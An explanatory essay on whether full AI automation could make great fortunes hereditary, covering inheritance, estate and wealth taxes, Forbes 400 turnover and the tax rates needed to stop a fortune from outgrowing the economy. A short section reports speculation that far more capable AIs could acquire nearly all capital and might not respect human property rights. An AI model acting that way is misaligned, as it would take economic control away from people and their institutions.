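# Preventing hereditary wealth when AI capital replaces wages: lessons from inheritance taxes and their repeal

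## Capital income, inheritance and the ways of taxing it

Inheritance taxes are taxes on wealth passed on at death. Governments have levied them to raise money and, in some periods, to keep large fortunes from lasting for generations. Many rich countries still have one, though it usually raises little, and several have repealed theirs. These taxes have drawn new interest from economists who expect artificial intelligence and robots to take over most work, because people would then live mainly off what they own, which would depend increasingly on what their parents left them.

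### Income, wealth and who owns it

Income is the money a person receives over a year. Wealth, or net worth, is everything a person owns at one moment, minus everything they owe. Income from work consists mostly of wages and salaries. Income from capital comes from owning assets and includes dividends, interest, rent and profits. A nurse who earns $80,000 a year and holds $100,000 of shares with a 5% annual return has $80,000 of income from work and $5,000 from capital.

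National income is divided into the labor share, which is paid for work, and the capital share, which is paid to owners of capital. The capital share equals the country's wealth, measured in years of national income, times the average return on that wealth. If wealth is worth six years of income and returns 5%, owners receive 30% of national income. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, puts the historical range for developed countries at 20 to 40%, with a recent rise to as much as 44% in one measure of American business.

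Capital income is much more unequal than income from work. This is partly because people can accumulate capital without limit and pass it on, whereas each person has only one brain and must do their own work in person (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*).

Economists often summarize inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It equals the average gap between all pairs of people, divided by twice the average holding. Trammell and Patel give an American Gini of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. So two Americans picked at random differ, on average, by 0.84 times the average income and 1.5 times the average wealth.

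Newer Federal Reserve figures suggest that 0.75 is more likely too low than too high. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports the Federal Reserve's wealth shares for the second quarter of 2026. The table compares them with the 2023 breakdown of household-owned public stock that Trammell and Patel use.

| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of all net worth, mid-2026 | Share of public stock, 2023 |
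|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 32.5% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | 6% |
| Bottom 50% | 2.3% | 1% |

The net worth column gives a Gini of about 0.75 if we assume that every household within a group owns the same amount. The true figure on the Fed's definition of wealth must be higher, because wealth also varies within each group (the top 0.1% alone hold 15% of the total). The average household in the top 1% owns about 700 times as much as the average household in the bottom half.

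The top 1%'s share of wealth is the highest since the series began in 1989, and the richest within that group have gained disproportionately. Osmonbekov (2026), in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, put the average fortune in the top 0.1% at more than $200 million. That group's wealth has more than doubled since 2019, while the wealth of the rest of the top 1% grew 68%. Wealth can become more concentrated even while incomes become slightly more equal. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found that income inequality fell slightly between the two surveys, with median family income up 7% after inflation and mean income down 6%.

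The top 1% of Americans owned 50.9% of stocks in mid-2026 and the bottom half owned 0.6%, according to Fed figures reported in International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), a series from the Fed's public database FRED, put the bottom half's share at 1.1% only one quarter earlier. A data revision may well explain the difference, so small changes should not be given much weight. In both releases, the bottom half owns around 1% of the stock market.

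### Three routes to owning something

Most people who have wealth saved it from their wages. They spend it in retirement, and until then their savings pay for equipment that makes the next generation's work more productive. Trammell and Patel regard this as the main way wealth currently passes between generations, since the young receive it as higher wages even if they inherit nothing.

A second route is to found a firm or join one very early. A good deal of economic growth comes from small companies that expand very fast while still private, and most of the gain goes to their founders, early employees and a few private investors. This makes each generation more unequal, but it also brings new people to the top, because the largest new fortunes do not all go to those who were already the richest.

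The remaining route is inheritance, including gifts from living parents. A 2021 study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, compared inheritances across 16 of them. According to its *Summary and recommendations*, the average inheritance in the poorest fifth of households by wealth ranged from about $300 to $11,000 depending on the country, and in the richest fifth from about $30,000 to $526,000. Even so, small inheritances can make a country more equal. A poor household that inherits $10,000 may double its wealth, while a rich one that inherits $500,000 may add only a tenth. The OECD adds that the effect may not last, because poorer heirs are more likely to spend the money.

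It is hard to settle how much of today's wealth was inherited and how much was saved, partly because the answer depends on how the returns on an inheritance are counted. Suppose someone inherits $1 million at 30 and leaves it invested at 5% a year. At 60 the account holds about $4.3 million. One economist could count all of it as inherited, while another could count $3.3 million of it as the heir's own saving. The OECD reports some evidence that the inherited share of private wealth has grown in some countries in recent decades.

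### How much changes hands each year

The yearly flow of inheritance is easier to pin down, because it follows from three numbers:

inheritance flow ÷ national income = (total wealth ÷ national income) × death rate × (average wealth of the dead ÷ average wealth of the living)

This is an accounting identity, so it holds under any theory of saving. Suppose a country of one million people has a national income of $50 billion and total wealth of $300 billion. Its wealth-to-income ratio is 6, and the average person owns $300,000. Each year 1% of the population, or 10,000 people, dies. Most of them are old and have had time to save, so assume they own 1.5 times the average, or $450,000 each. Together they leave $4.5 billion, which is 9% of national income, or 6 × 0.01 × 1.5.

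Each of the three numbers can change. If higher asset prices raise the wealth-to-income ratio from 6 to 8, the flow rises to 12% of national income. If people live longer, fewer die each year, but those who do may be richer. With a death rate of 0.8% and a relative wealth of 1.9, these two effects offset each other and the flow stays at about 9%. Greater wealth at death is plausible in the United States, where people over 75 are now the richest age group and their net worth rose 37% in three years, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*.

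In the example, 1.5% of all wealth changes hands at death every year. *Oregon's Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains* (Megaw, 2026) reports that American households owned $195.9 trillion in mid-2026, and 1.5% of that would be about $2.9 trillion a year. This is only a rough guide to what children receive, since a good part goes first to a surviving spouse and some goes to charity, while lifetime gifts would add to what they receive.

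Annual inheritances also become larger relative to wages as the labor share falls. If the labor share is 70%, workers in the imaginary country earn $35 billion a year, and inheritances equal 13% of that. If the labor share were 10%, the same inheritances would nearly equal total wages.

### Five taxes on one fortune

In everyday use, "inheritance tax" means any tax on wealth passed on at death, but legislators have designed these taxes quite differently. Suppose a widow dies with $10 million and leaves half to each of her two children, Ann and Ben. Ben has already inherited $3 million from an aunt. Assume that each tax on transfers exempts the first $2 million and takes 40% of the rest, and that an annual wealth tax has the same exemption and a rate of 2%.

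| Tax | What it falls on | The bill |
|---|---|---|
| Estate tax | Everything the widow leaves, before the children divide it | 40% of $8 million = $3.2 million |
| Inheritance tax | What each child receives from her | 40% of $3 million, twice = $2.4 million |
| Accessions tax | All gifts and bequests a person receives over a lifetime | Ann $1.2 million, Ben $2 million = $3.2 million |
| Gift tax | What the widow gives away while alive | Nothing here, as she made no gifts |
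| Wealth tax | What a living person owns, usually every year | 2% of $8 million = $160,000 a year while she lives |

The estate tax is $3.2 million however the widow divides her money. The inheritance tax would be $3.2 million if Ann took everything, but zero if five heirs took $2 million each. In principle, this gives rich people a reason to divide their wealth among more heirs, though the OECD notes that there is little evidence that they do.

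An accessions tax is based on the total each person has received in gifts and inheritances over their lifetime, so the tax is the same whether a fortune arrives in one bequest or in twenty gifts from six relatives. Ben used up his $2 million exemption on his aunt's money, so he owes 40% of the whole $5 million from his mother, while Ann still has her exemption. The OECD considers this kind of tax particularly fair and efficient, but it requires a record of what each person has received since birth, and transfers across borders complicate it further.

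A gift tax exists largely to stop people from avoiding the other taxes by giving their wealth away before they die. Without one, the widow could give each child $4 million the year before her death, leave an estate of $2 million, and owe no estate tax. If a gift tax has the same 40% rate and shares a single $2 million exemption with the estate tax, the family owes $3.2 million whether she makes the gifts or leaves everything at her death.

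The wealth tax is due every year while the owner is alive. If the widow's fortune stays at $10 million for 30 years, she pays a total of $4.8 million, more than any of the taxes at death would collect. Ann and Ben then inherit without further tax and start paying the wealth tax on their own holdings. The drawback is that someone has to value the fortune 30 times, whereas an estate tax needs only one valuation.

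Most OECD countries with a tax on bequests charge the recipients. At the time of the 2021 study, Denmark, Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States had estate taxes, and Ireland taxed what each person received over a lifetime. Estate taxes are probably the easiest to collect, because the tax authority deals with one estate instead of several heirs.

### Headline rates and what people pay

The 40% in the example is a marginal rate, the tax on each dollar above the exemption. The effective rate is the tax paid as a share of all the wealth passed on. On paper, an exemption makes even a flat tax progressive, because the effective rate rises with the size of the estate. Under the estate tax above, a $2.5 million estate owes $200,000, an effective rate of 8%. The widow's $10 million estate pays 32%, and a $100 million estate pays just over 39%.

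Reliefs can reverse this. Many countries exempt or undervalue family firms and farms, a provision known as business relief. Suppose $80 million of the $100 million estate is shares in an exempt family company. Tax is then due on only $18 million, and the bill is $7.2 million, an effective rate of about 7%. That is less than a quarter of the rate the widow's estate pays. The OECD found that reliefs for business assets go mostly to the very wealthy. The statutory rate alone is therefore poor evidence of how heavily a country taxes large fortunes.

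Exemptions also determine how many families pay the tax. In the OECD's study, exemptions for transfers to children ranged from about $17,000 in Brussels to $11.6 million in the United States. *Inheritance, Estate And Gift Taxes Could Play A Stronger Role*, an OECD press release published by Scoop, reports that the share of estates paying tax varied accordingly: 0.2% in the United States, 3.9% in the United Kingdom, 12.7% in the canton of Zurich and 48% in Brussels. The British share had risen to around 5% of deaths by 2022–23, according to the IFS, a British economic research institute.

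In 2021, 24 OECD countries taxed inheritances, estates or gifts, and ten had abolished such taxes since the early 1970s. The taxes raised an average of 0.5% of tax revenue in the countries that had them, and more than 1% only in Belgium, France, Japan and Korea. When countries without such taxes are included, the average was 0.36% in 2019, down from a peak of 1.27% in 1965, according to the Tax Foundation, an American tax research group. The OECD attributes the low revenue mainly to exemptions for close relatives, to reliefs for homes, businesses, farms, pensions and life insurance, and to the ease of giving wealth away before death.

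The inheritance-flow formula helps show how light this is. Taxes of all kinds take roughly a third of national income in a typical OECD country, so 0.5% of tax revenue is about 0.17% of national income. If inheritances equal 9% of national income, as in the imaginary country, governments that tax them collect around 2% of the amount inherited.

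## Why full automation could make fortunes hereditary

As the labor share falls, inheritances grow relative to wages even if families leave no more than before. In December 2025, Trammell and Patel argued that without strong redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs. They define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, even for high wages, but production would no longer depend on them.

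The argument has five premises:

1. Machines replace labor so completely that the capital share rises towards 100%.
2. People own very unequal amounts of capital when this happens.
3. Some owners, mostly the richest, go on saving more and earning higher returns than the rest.
4. No war, collapse or spendthrift heir breaks up the largest fortunes.
5. Governments do little to redistribute capital.

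Unequal ownership and a capital share near 100% would be enough to make incomes extremely unequal. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the American Gini for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, the same as the Gini for wealth. Trammell and Patel expect it to rise further, because poorer people own assets that would gain less. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making computers, robots or energy. Company shares would gain the most, and the Gini for share ownership is already above 0.9. The income Gini might therefore settle at about 0.95, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The argument's other premises are meant to explain why inequality would not settle at any level.

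### Why more capital has not meant a larger capital share

A carpenter with two hands gets little from a third hammer. As long as production needs workers, each extra machine adds less than the one before, while each worker becomes more valuable. Economists often describe this with a CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution":

Y = [a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

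Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, and a sets how much weight capital has. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms swap labor for capital: if wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms use about σ% more capital per worker. Suppose that each unit of capital and labor earns what the last unit adds to output. Then

capital share ÷ labor share = (a ÷ (1−a)) × (K ÷ L)^((σ−1)/σ)

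In this example, the capital share starts at one third, so the ratio on the left is 0.5, and the capital stock then grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, the ratio falls to 0.05 and the capital share falls to about 5%. If σ is 2, the exponent is ½, the ratio rises to 1.58 and the capital share rises to about 61%. The table gives the other results as multiples of their starting values.

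| Elasticity (σ) | Capital share | Output | Return per unit of capital | Total capital income | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.4 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 33% | 2.2 | 0.22 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 61% | 3.0 | 0.54 | 5.4 | 1.7 |

When σ is below 1, capital and labor are gross complements. In the top row, the owners' combined income falls by four fifths because they have accumulated so much capital, and workers' pay doubles. When σ is above 1, capital and labor are gross substitutes, and owners get richer by accumulating. Wages still rise in the bottom row, so pay can rise even as labor's share of income falls. As capital accumulates, the return on it falls toward zero when σ is 0.5, but never drops below a third of its starting level when σ is 2.

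Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that capital and labor have been gross substitutes for centuries. On this view, the rich accumulate wealth faster than everyone else, and inequality grows until a war or a spendthrift heir reverses it. Trammell and Patel, like most economists, think this is wrong about the past. If it were right, only coincidence would explain why the capital share stayed roughly constant while machines multiplied. Inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labor, which suggests that labor was the scarce input. Growth should also have accelerated, since capital could have multiplied without more workers, yet the leading economies have grown fairly steadily. Trammell and Patel also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which suggests that capital and labor have not been gross substitutes, at least in the United States.

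Piketty's evidence on this point, they say, rests on Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century. Both countries had unusually little capital relative to output, and capital's share of income fell, whereas it should have risen if capital and labor were complements. Heavy regulation of capital may explain the fall. It may also be an artifact of the data, because when the economist Matthew Rognlie excluded housing and adjusted for depreciation and changing prices, the capital stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions.

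They expect Piketty to be right about the future because robots and AI would supply the missing labor. In a model by Growiec and colleagues, however, labor's share of income goes to zero only if AI can do every essential task. Machines in the model always need instructions, from people or from AI. If AI remains a tool, human thinking stays scarce and keeps a stable share of income. If AI takes over some essential tasks entirely, output rises much more, and inequality may stay high for a long time. But workers move into the remaining tasks, where their scarcity raises their pay, and in the long run income divides the same way as if AI had remained a tool.

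Under full automation, chips, robots and other physical capital become the bottleneck, because AI software can spread quickly to any hardware that will run it. The share of income going to the owners of this physical capital approaches 100%. Growiec and colleagues assume that capital ownership stays as unequal as it is now, so in their model income inequality rises only to the level of capital inequality. Trammell and Patel have to show why ownership itself would become more concentrated.

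### Meade's sugar island

According to openDemocracy's *Citizen ownership*, the British economist James Meade advised the Labour government of 1945–50 and later won a Nobel prize. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), Meade thought that automation was making the distribution of property more important, and he used Mauritius to illustrate the problem. Sugar made up 99% of the island's exports, and a small group of rich families owned the big factories and most of the good land. After the island eliminated malaria, the death rate fell from about 44 to 14 per thousand and the population began to grow by 3% a year.

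With so many workers, low wages were efficient. The estates would weed by hand instead of importing herbicides, and new industries would have a chance to compete. But in the extreme case, where one more worker adds nothing to output, the efficient wage is zero and all income goes to the owners of property, the "sugar barons". Unions had pushed sugar wages up by about 45% between 1956 and 1959. That gave workers more of the island's wealth, but in Meade's view it also discouraged employers from hiring them.

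Robots would have much the same effect as the population boom in Mauritius, since each one adds to the supply of labor. Meade's solution was to let wages settle at their efficient level and to spread the ownership of property. If every citizen owned a fair share, he wrote, the automated economy could produce a "wonderful culture" in which people received much of their income from pooled investments. He begged British readers not to reply that it couldn't be done, and pointed out that Sweden already taxed capital gains, wealth, gifts and bequests progressively.

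### How the largest fortunes would pull ahead

Wages are the main way for people without rich parents to acquire wealth. In the imaginary country from the previous section, the average person owns $300,000 and wages come to $35,000 a head. Someone who saves a fifth of that would put aside $300,000 in 43 years, before counting any returns. If the labor share fell to 10%, wages would be $5,000 a head and saving the same amount at the same rate would take 300 years. An automated country would probably be much richer, so wages might be higher than this, but the average fortune would be larger too.

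Trammell and Patel also expect older people's savings to stop raising young workers' wages. A child's place in the wealth distribution would then depend on how much wealth the parents had per child and how much they passed on. A family that squandered its fortune could hardly ever earn it back. Poor countries would also struggle to catch up, since they have been doing so by combining imported equipment with cheap labor.

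Differences in saving would compound. When all income comes from capital, a family's wealth grows each year by the return multiplied by the fraction of income it saves. Suppose one family saves 90% of its income and another saves 70%. At a 5% return, their fortunes grow by 4.5% and 3.5% a year, and after a century the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's is 2.6 times what it was at the start. At a 20% return, the growth rates are 18% and 14%, and the ratio grows by a factor of about 31. Trammell and Patel think returns under full automation would probably be many times higher than 5%. The argument applies whatever the reason some families save more, as long as they keep doing so.

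How much risk people take also affects who ends up with the wealth. An asset that gains 60% in good years and loses 40% in bad ones has an average return of 10%, but an investor who owns nothing else loses 4% over one good year and one bad one. Someone who keeps half their money in cash, and restores that balance each year, gains 4% over the same two years. The Kelly rule is a formula for the amount of risk that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly own nearly everything, given enough time.

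The rich may also earn higher returns than other investors. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments had the highest returns from 1980 to 2010, which he attributed to their ability to hire better managers and invest in more kinds of assets. The rich also have better access to fast-growing private companies. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They link the rise to technology that outsiders find hard to value.

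This is probably the weakest of the mechanisms, and Trammell has since become less worried about it. In Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, a 2026 interview, he guessed that it would become easier for ordinary people to own a share of the whole market, and that AI might make it cheaper for companies to go public. If so, differences in saving would have to be the main reason fortunes became hereditary.

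Until now, new founders have kept displacing inherited fortunes among the richest. In a fully automated economy, Trammell and Patel write, the entrepreneurs would themselves be "pieces of capital", and whoever owned the AI that started a company would own the company. New firms could still overtake old ones, but the gains would go to existing owners of capital.

Finally, AI could make it harder for heirs to spend down a fortune. Some families already use trusts that support their descendants without letting them spend the capital quickly. An AI agent might follow a trust's instructions more reliably than a human trustee, and for longer. Families with the most to lose from one reckless generation would have a strong reason to use such an agent.

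### Why great fortunes have usually faded

Past turnover among the richest Americans gives some reason to doubt this argument. In *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, Arnott, Bernstein and Wu (2015) followed the Forbes 400, an annual list of the richest Americans, from 1982 to 2014. Only 34 of the people on the first list were also on the last. Counting relatives, 69 of the 297 original families remained, and they held 39% of the list's wealth. On average, the families on a given year's list held less than half of the list's wealth 23 years later.

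Older fortunes did worse. Relative to GDP per head, the ten richest families of 1918 lost about half their wealth every 13 years until they dropped out of the rankings. The Rockefellers' fortune fell 97%, from nearly two million times GDP per head in 1918 to 51,000 times in 2014.

These figures overstate how much the families lost. The Rockefeller total for 2014 counts only David Rockefeller, the one member still on the list, although the family had hundreds of other members. Dropping off the list is also weak evidence of decline, because the entry threshold rose from $75 million to about $1.5 billion. A family that only just qualified in 1982 could have multiplied its money by 15 and still dropped off the list.

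Arnott and colleagues also estimated how much the original fortunes grew, counting those that left the list up to the year they left. Their most likely figure is a sixfold increase over 32 years. A simple portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds would have grown 28-fold for an investor who paid no taxes and spent nothing. By the paper's figures, GDP per head rose about fourfold in the same period, before adjusting for inflation. So the fortunes of 1982 grew far more slowly than the market, but they still seem to have outgrown the average American's income.

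Turnover in the Forbes 400 has also slowed. Fernholz and Hagler (2024), in *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, linked family members across generations from 1985 to 2020. The correlation between families' ranks five years apart, which equals 1 when no family changes place, rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to above 0.7 in the 2010s. Far fewer new families entered the top 50 and top 100. Part of the change may not be real, since Forbes probably got better at finding rich people, which made its list more stable.

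Heirs are more likely to remain on the Forbes 400 than its overall turnover suggests. In *The enduring importance of family wealth*, Korom, Lutter and Beckert (2017) found that, other things being equal, heirs were more likely than self-made entrepreneurs to stay on the list, although they tended to slip down it. Entrepreneurs were more likely to climb. The researchers think heirs last because rich families keep control of companies and have access to sophisticated financial advice.

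The list's members have nevertheless become more likely to be self-made. In a study cited by Korom and colleagues, Steven Kaplan and Joshua Rauh found that the share of members who were the first in their family to run their business rose from 40% in 1982 to 69% in 2011. Founders may have replaced many of the heirs on the list and then kept their places. If so, it won't be clear whether today's fortunes last until those founders die.

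### What would still break up a fortune

Arnott and colleagues list ten things that erode inherited wealth: low returns, investment fees, income and capital gains taxes, bad investments, charity, rising expectations of comfort, division among children, estate taxes, legal battles and spending. If each takes a hypothetical 1% of the fortune a year, a 5% return becomes a 5% annual loss and the fortune halves in 14 years.

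High returns alone would not keep an old fortune from shrinking relative to others. With a 20% annual return and the same ten percentage points of costs, the family would double its money about every seven years, but its share of total wealth would still fall if other people's wealth grew by 15% a year. To keep its position, the family would need its costs to fall relative to everyone else's.

Automation would probably reduce some of these costs. Good AI advice should prevent many foolish investments, and it could lower fees and legal bills. Taxes would survive only if voters or rulers wanted them to.

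Families would still divide their money among children, which shrinks a fortune by about 2.3% a year if it halves every 30 years. But division matters less when the rich marry each other, because two equally rich heirs with two children can leave each child as much as each parent inherited. The rich would also still give to charity, though a foundation that spends slowly can itself become a permanent fortune. American foundations generally have to pay out 5% of their assets a year, which would be little if returns were several times higher.

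That leaves spending, which may matter most. Even in economic models where the return on capital exceeds growth, wealth distributions stabilize mainly because the rich spend money, according to an article from PBS, the American public broadcaster. Automation would not stop anyone from spending, but if a handful of rich families save nearly everything while the rest spend freely, that handful will eventually own most of the capital.

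Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, doubted in Patel's interview that many people want wealth for its own sake. He argued that past industrial titans wanted admiration and built libraries to get it. Trammell answered that some people have always kept accumulating wealth, but they have not taken over the economy because their children squandered the money or their foundations spent it.

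Patel offered another reason why the Rockefellers faded. Before index funds, a family could not simply buy a share of the whole economy. Most of today's value comes from companies that grew out of a tiny part of the economy of a century ago, and families that missed those companies fell behind. Index funds now let an heir avoid that mistake cheaply, at least with public companies, so even without AI, the decline of past fortunes may be a poor guide to whether today's will last.

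### If people still want people

Full automation may never arrive in the sense the argument requires. Imas thinks people will keep paying for some work because a human does it. A doctor might leave the paperwork and most of the diagnosis to AI and still be worth paying to deliver the news and offer support. In one of his experiments, people bidding real money for an art print valued a unique print much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell a lot, while the price of the AI print stayed the same. Imas takes this to mean that buyers wanted a connection with the artist.

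If people tired of machine-made goods quickly enough, they would spend a growing share of their income on goods made by people, and the labor share could stay high even with robots everywhere. Computing shows this is possible. Patel noted that the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing has declined. He also noted that an H100, a common AI chip, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, because better models have made computing more useful.

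Trammell expects new products to keep people interested in what machines can make. An economist in Mongolia in the distant past might have predicted that people would soon have enough yurts and yogurt and would spend any extra money on singers, but people found other things to buy. Trammell adds that people who never tire of what machines make have more reason to save, so in the long run their tastes would shape most spending. His reply is plausible but speculative, and Imas stressed that economists lack the data on demand to settle the question.

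### If AIs own the capital

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises and called it "basic math". But he objected to premises they left unstated, such as that humans stay in control and remain the main owners of capital. If AIs can own property, he argued, those that invest for the highest returns should end up with nearly all of it. If they cannot, it is hard to see how they could trade and run businesses. He also saw little reason why far more capable AIs would respect human property rights.

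Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, raised a related problem in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay. Rapid change creates new forms of capital, and AIs would know better than people which ones to buy. The human share of capital could then fall to roughly zero without anyone taking people's property.

Growiec and colleagues describe a scenario in which competition pushes companies to give AI more and more authority. People keep their property, but the AI economy outgrows the human one. Inequality among humans might rise at first, then fall as the capital they own matters less and less. Hereditary wealth would stop being the main problem, but only because humans would no longer own most of the wealth.

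Trammell and Patel explore what follows if humans remain the owners, so this objection applies more to their scenario than to their reasoning. It may be hard to tell, though, whether humans are still the owners. If an AI trustee manages a fortune forever and rarely lets the heirs use it, the family legally owns the money but controls very little of it.

Mowshowitz also expects such a world to have cured aging. The largest fortunes would then stay with their first owners, and an inheritance tax would have almost nothing to tax.

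### If everyone is rich

Another objection is that the inequality may not matter, even if it occurs. Mowshowitz would happily take a thousand times his present wealth and a life without aging, even if other people owned galaxies. But Patel finds it hard to justify a world in which Larry Page's heirs own galaxies, even if everyone else has an income of $10 million a year. Some economists care more about unequal consumption than unequal wealth, since a fortune that a billionaire never spends does little to raise that person's own standard of living.

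Mowshowitz takes one concern seriously, that wealth can buy political power. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who worries that the rich will tilt elections, pay bribes for pardons or buy news media. Generous payments to everyone else would not remove this danger, because the largest fortunes would remain intact. The political power of the rich could also threaten the payments themselves, since people who depended on them would have little bargaining power once nobody needed their work.

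Full automation would not by itself make everyone rich. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel, and someone with neither capital nor a useful wage would need help from a government or a charity. Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax would be enough to keep everyone in comfort in such a productive economy. Keeping the largest fortunes from growing faster than everyone else's would take a much heavier tax.

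## The tax rate that would stop a fortune from outgrowing the economy

The tax rate needed depends on how much faster the fortune grows than other people's wealth and how long it grows between tax bills. The yardstick below is a simplified calculation of those two effects. It does not come from the economic literature, which is mostly about which tax rate does the most good, given what the tax costs.

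### From saving rates to tax rates

A family's growth gap, d, is the yearly rate at which its wealth outgrows total wealth. When all income comes from capital, it depends only on saving rates and returns (the average counts each owner in proportion to their wealth):

d = family's (saving rate × return) − average (saving rate × return)

After T years, the family's share of total wealth is e^(dT) times what it was, where e is about 2.718. To bring the share back to its starting point, a tax at death has to leave the heirs 1 ÷ e^(dT) of the fortune, so

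tax rate = 1 − e^(−dT)

Suppose a family saves 90% of its income, the average owner saves 70%, both earn the same return, and 30 years pass between deaths. At a 10% return, the family's wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster than the average owner's (20% of 10%). Its share of wealth therefore grows 1.8-fold in a generation, and an inheritance tax of 45% cancels the gain.

| Return on capital | Growth gap per year | Family's share after 30 years, as a multiple | Tax at death, one heir | Tax at death, two heirs |
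|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 1.3 | 26% | none |
| 10% | 2% | 1.8 | 45% | none |
| 50% | 10% | 20 | 95% | 90% |
| 100% | 20% | 403 | 99.8% | 99.5% |

The last column shows the tax that would leave each of two children with the share their parent started with. At a 10% return, no tax is needed, because splitting the fortune already leaves each child with about 91% of that share. At a 50% return, splitting the fortune barely lowers the tax needed.

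These are effective rates, meaning the share of the whole fortune that the government actually collects. At a 50% return, if a tenth of the fortune escaped tax, the family's share would still double every generation even with a 100% tax on the rest. By the rough estimate given earlier, governments that tax inheritances now collect around 2% of the amount inherited.

The results are sensitive to some details. The return has to be net of depreciation, which may be fast. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year. A chip that earns half its price in a year would then have a net return of 20%, and the tax for one heir would be 70% instead of 95%. The formula also assumes that owners reinvest continuously. If they reinvested once a year, the 99.8% in the bottom row would be 96%. It also assumes that the people who receive the tax revenue keep it invested.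 If they spent it, total wealth would fall too, so the taxed families' share would fall less.

### Paying every year instead

A yearly wealth tax equal to the growth gap would also stop a fortune from outgrowing the economy, as the tax at death does. At a 50% return, the family would pay 10% of its wealth every year and its share would never rise. That is only a fifth of its income, the same proportion as a 2% tax when the return is 10%. Both rates assume the family pays by saving less rather than by cutting its spending.

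The tax at death has to be so much higher because it comes after 30 years of compounding. Over those 30 years, a family that began with 0.1% of all wealth would come to own 2% at a 50% return. At a 100% return the formula gives 40%, although a family that large would itself raise the average, which would narrow the gap between them.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares taxes in a computer simulation where some households persistently earn higher returns than others. Wealth taxes cut the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15, while an income tax that paid for a universal basic income left it almost unchanged. The ranking of the taxes is more informative than the exact figures, which depend mainly on how much returns differ between households.

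### Marriage and longer lives

The two-heir column applies if the children marry people without fortunes. If they marry equally rich heirs, the one-heir rates apply even to families with two children. For a rich couple with a single child, the rate would have to be higher still, at 73% with a 10% return and 97.5% with a 50% return. An accessions tax with rising rates would handle this fairly well, because it applies to the total the child receives from both sides of the family.

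Longer lives also raise the inheritance tax rate needed, because the fortune compounds for longer before it is taxed. With 60 years between deaths, the rate for a fortune left to one heir would be 70% at a 10% return and 99.8% at a 50% return. A yearly tax would work equally well however long owners lived, even if they never died.

Trammell and Patel expect parents to hand over more of their wealth while alive, because otherwise people could be many times richer in their last decades than for most of their lives. A gift tax would then collect some of the money earlier, but an owner could put off the tax by keeping the fortune.

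### Two theories of the best rate

Economists who study inheritance taxes usually weigh the benefit to people who inherit little against the harm to those who leave or receive bequests. They have reached very different conclusions.

*Progressive Estate Taxation* (Farhi and Werning, 2010) models parents who differ in productivity and who work, spend and leave bequests to their children. If the government cares about children only as much as their parents do, it should tax earnings but not bequests. But then a child's standard of living depends entirely on the parents' luck. If the government also gives children's welfare some weight of its own, it should subsidize bequests, because parents don't fully take their benefit into account. The subsidy should be largest for small bequests, because an extra dollar helps a poor child most. Under one common assumption about how people value money, a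 child who will consume ten times as much as another gets a tenth of the subsidy rate.

The best tax in this model is therefore a subsidy whose rate falls as bequests grow. Farhi and Werning also considered a government that rules out subsidies. If the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, that government should exempt small bequests and tax large ones at rising rates. Rich parents then leave less, capital becomes scarcer, and smaller savers earn a higher return. If the return is fixed, the tax can't raise what smaller savers earn, and the best rate is zero. Full automation comes close to a fixed return, since more capital would barely lower it.

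Farhi and Werning's subsidies would still narrow the gap between families, because a family's share of wealth depends on how the government treats it relative to others. In a version of their model with endless generations, the advantage of having rich ancestors fades and inequality settles at a stable level. But subsidies alone could hardly offset the growth in the table, since the government would have to multiply everyone else's bequests by 20 to match a 20-fold gain.

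Piketty and Saez (2012), in *A Theory of Optimal Inheritance Taxation*, found that the best rate for people who inherit nothing might be 50–60%. These people gain because the revenue lets the government cut taxes on their wages, but they lose when they want to leave something themselves. Apart from a small adjustment for how taxes affect work, the formula is

best rate = [1 − m × b ÷ (y × k)] ÷ (1 + ε)

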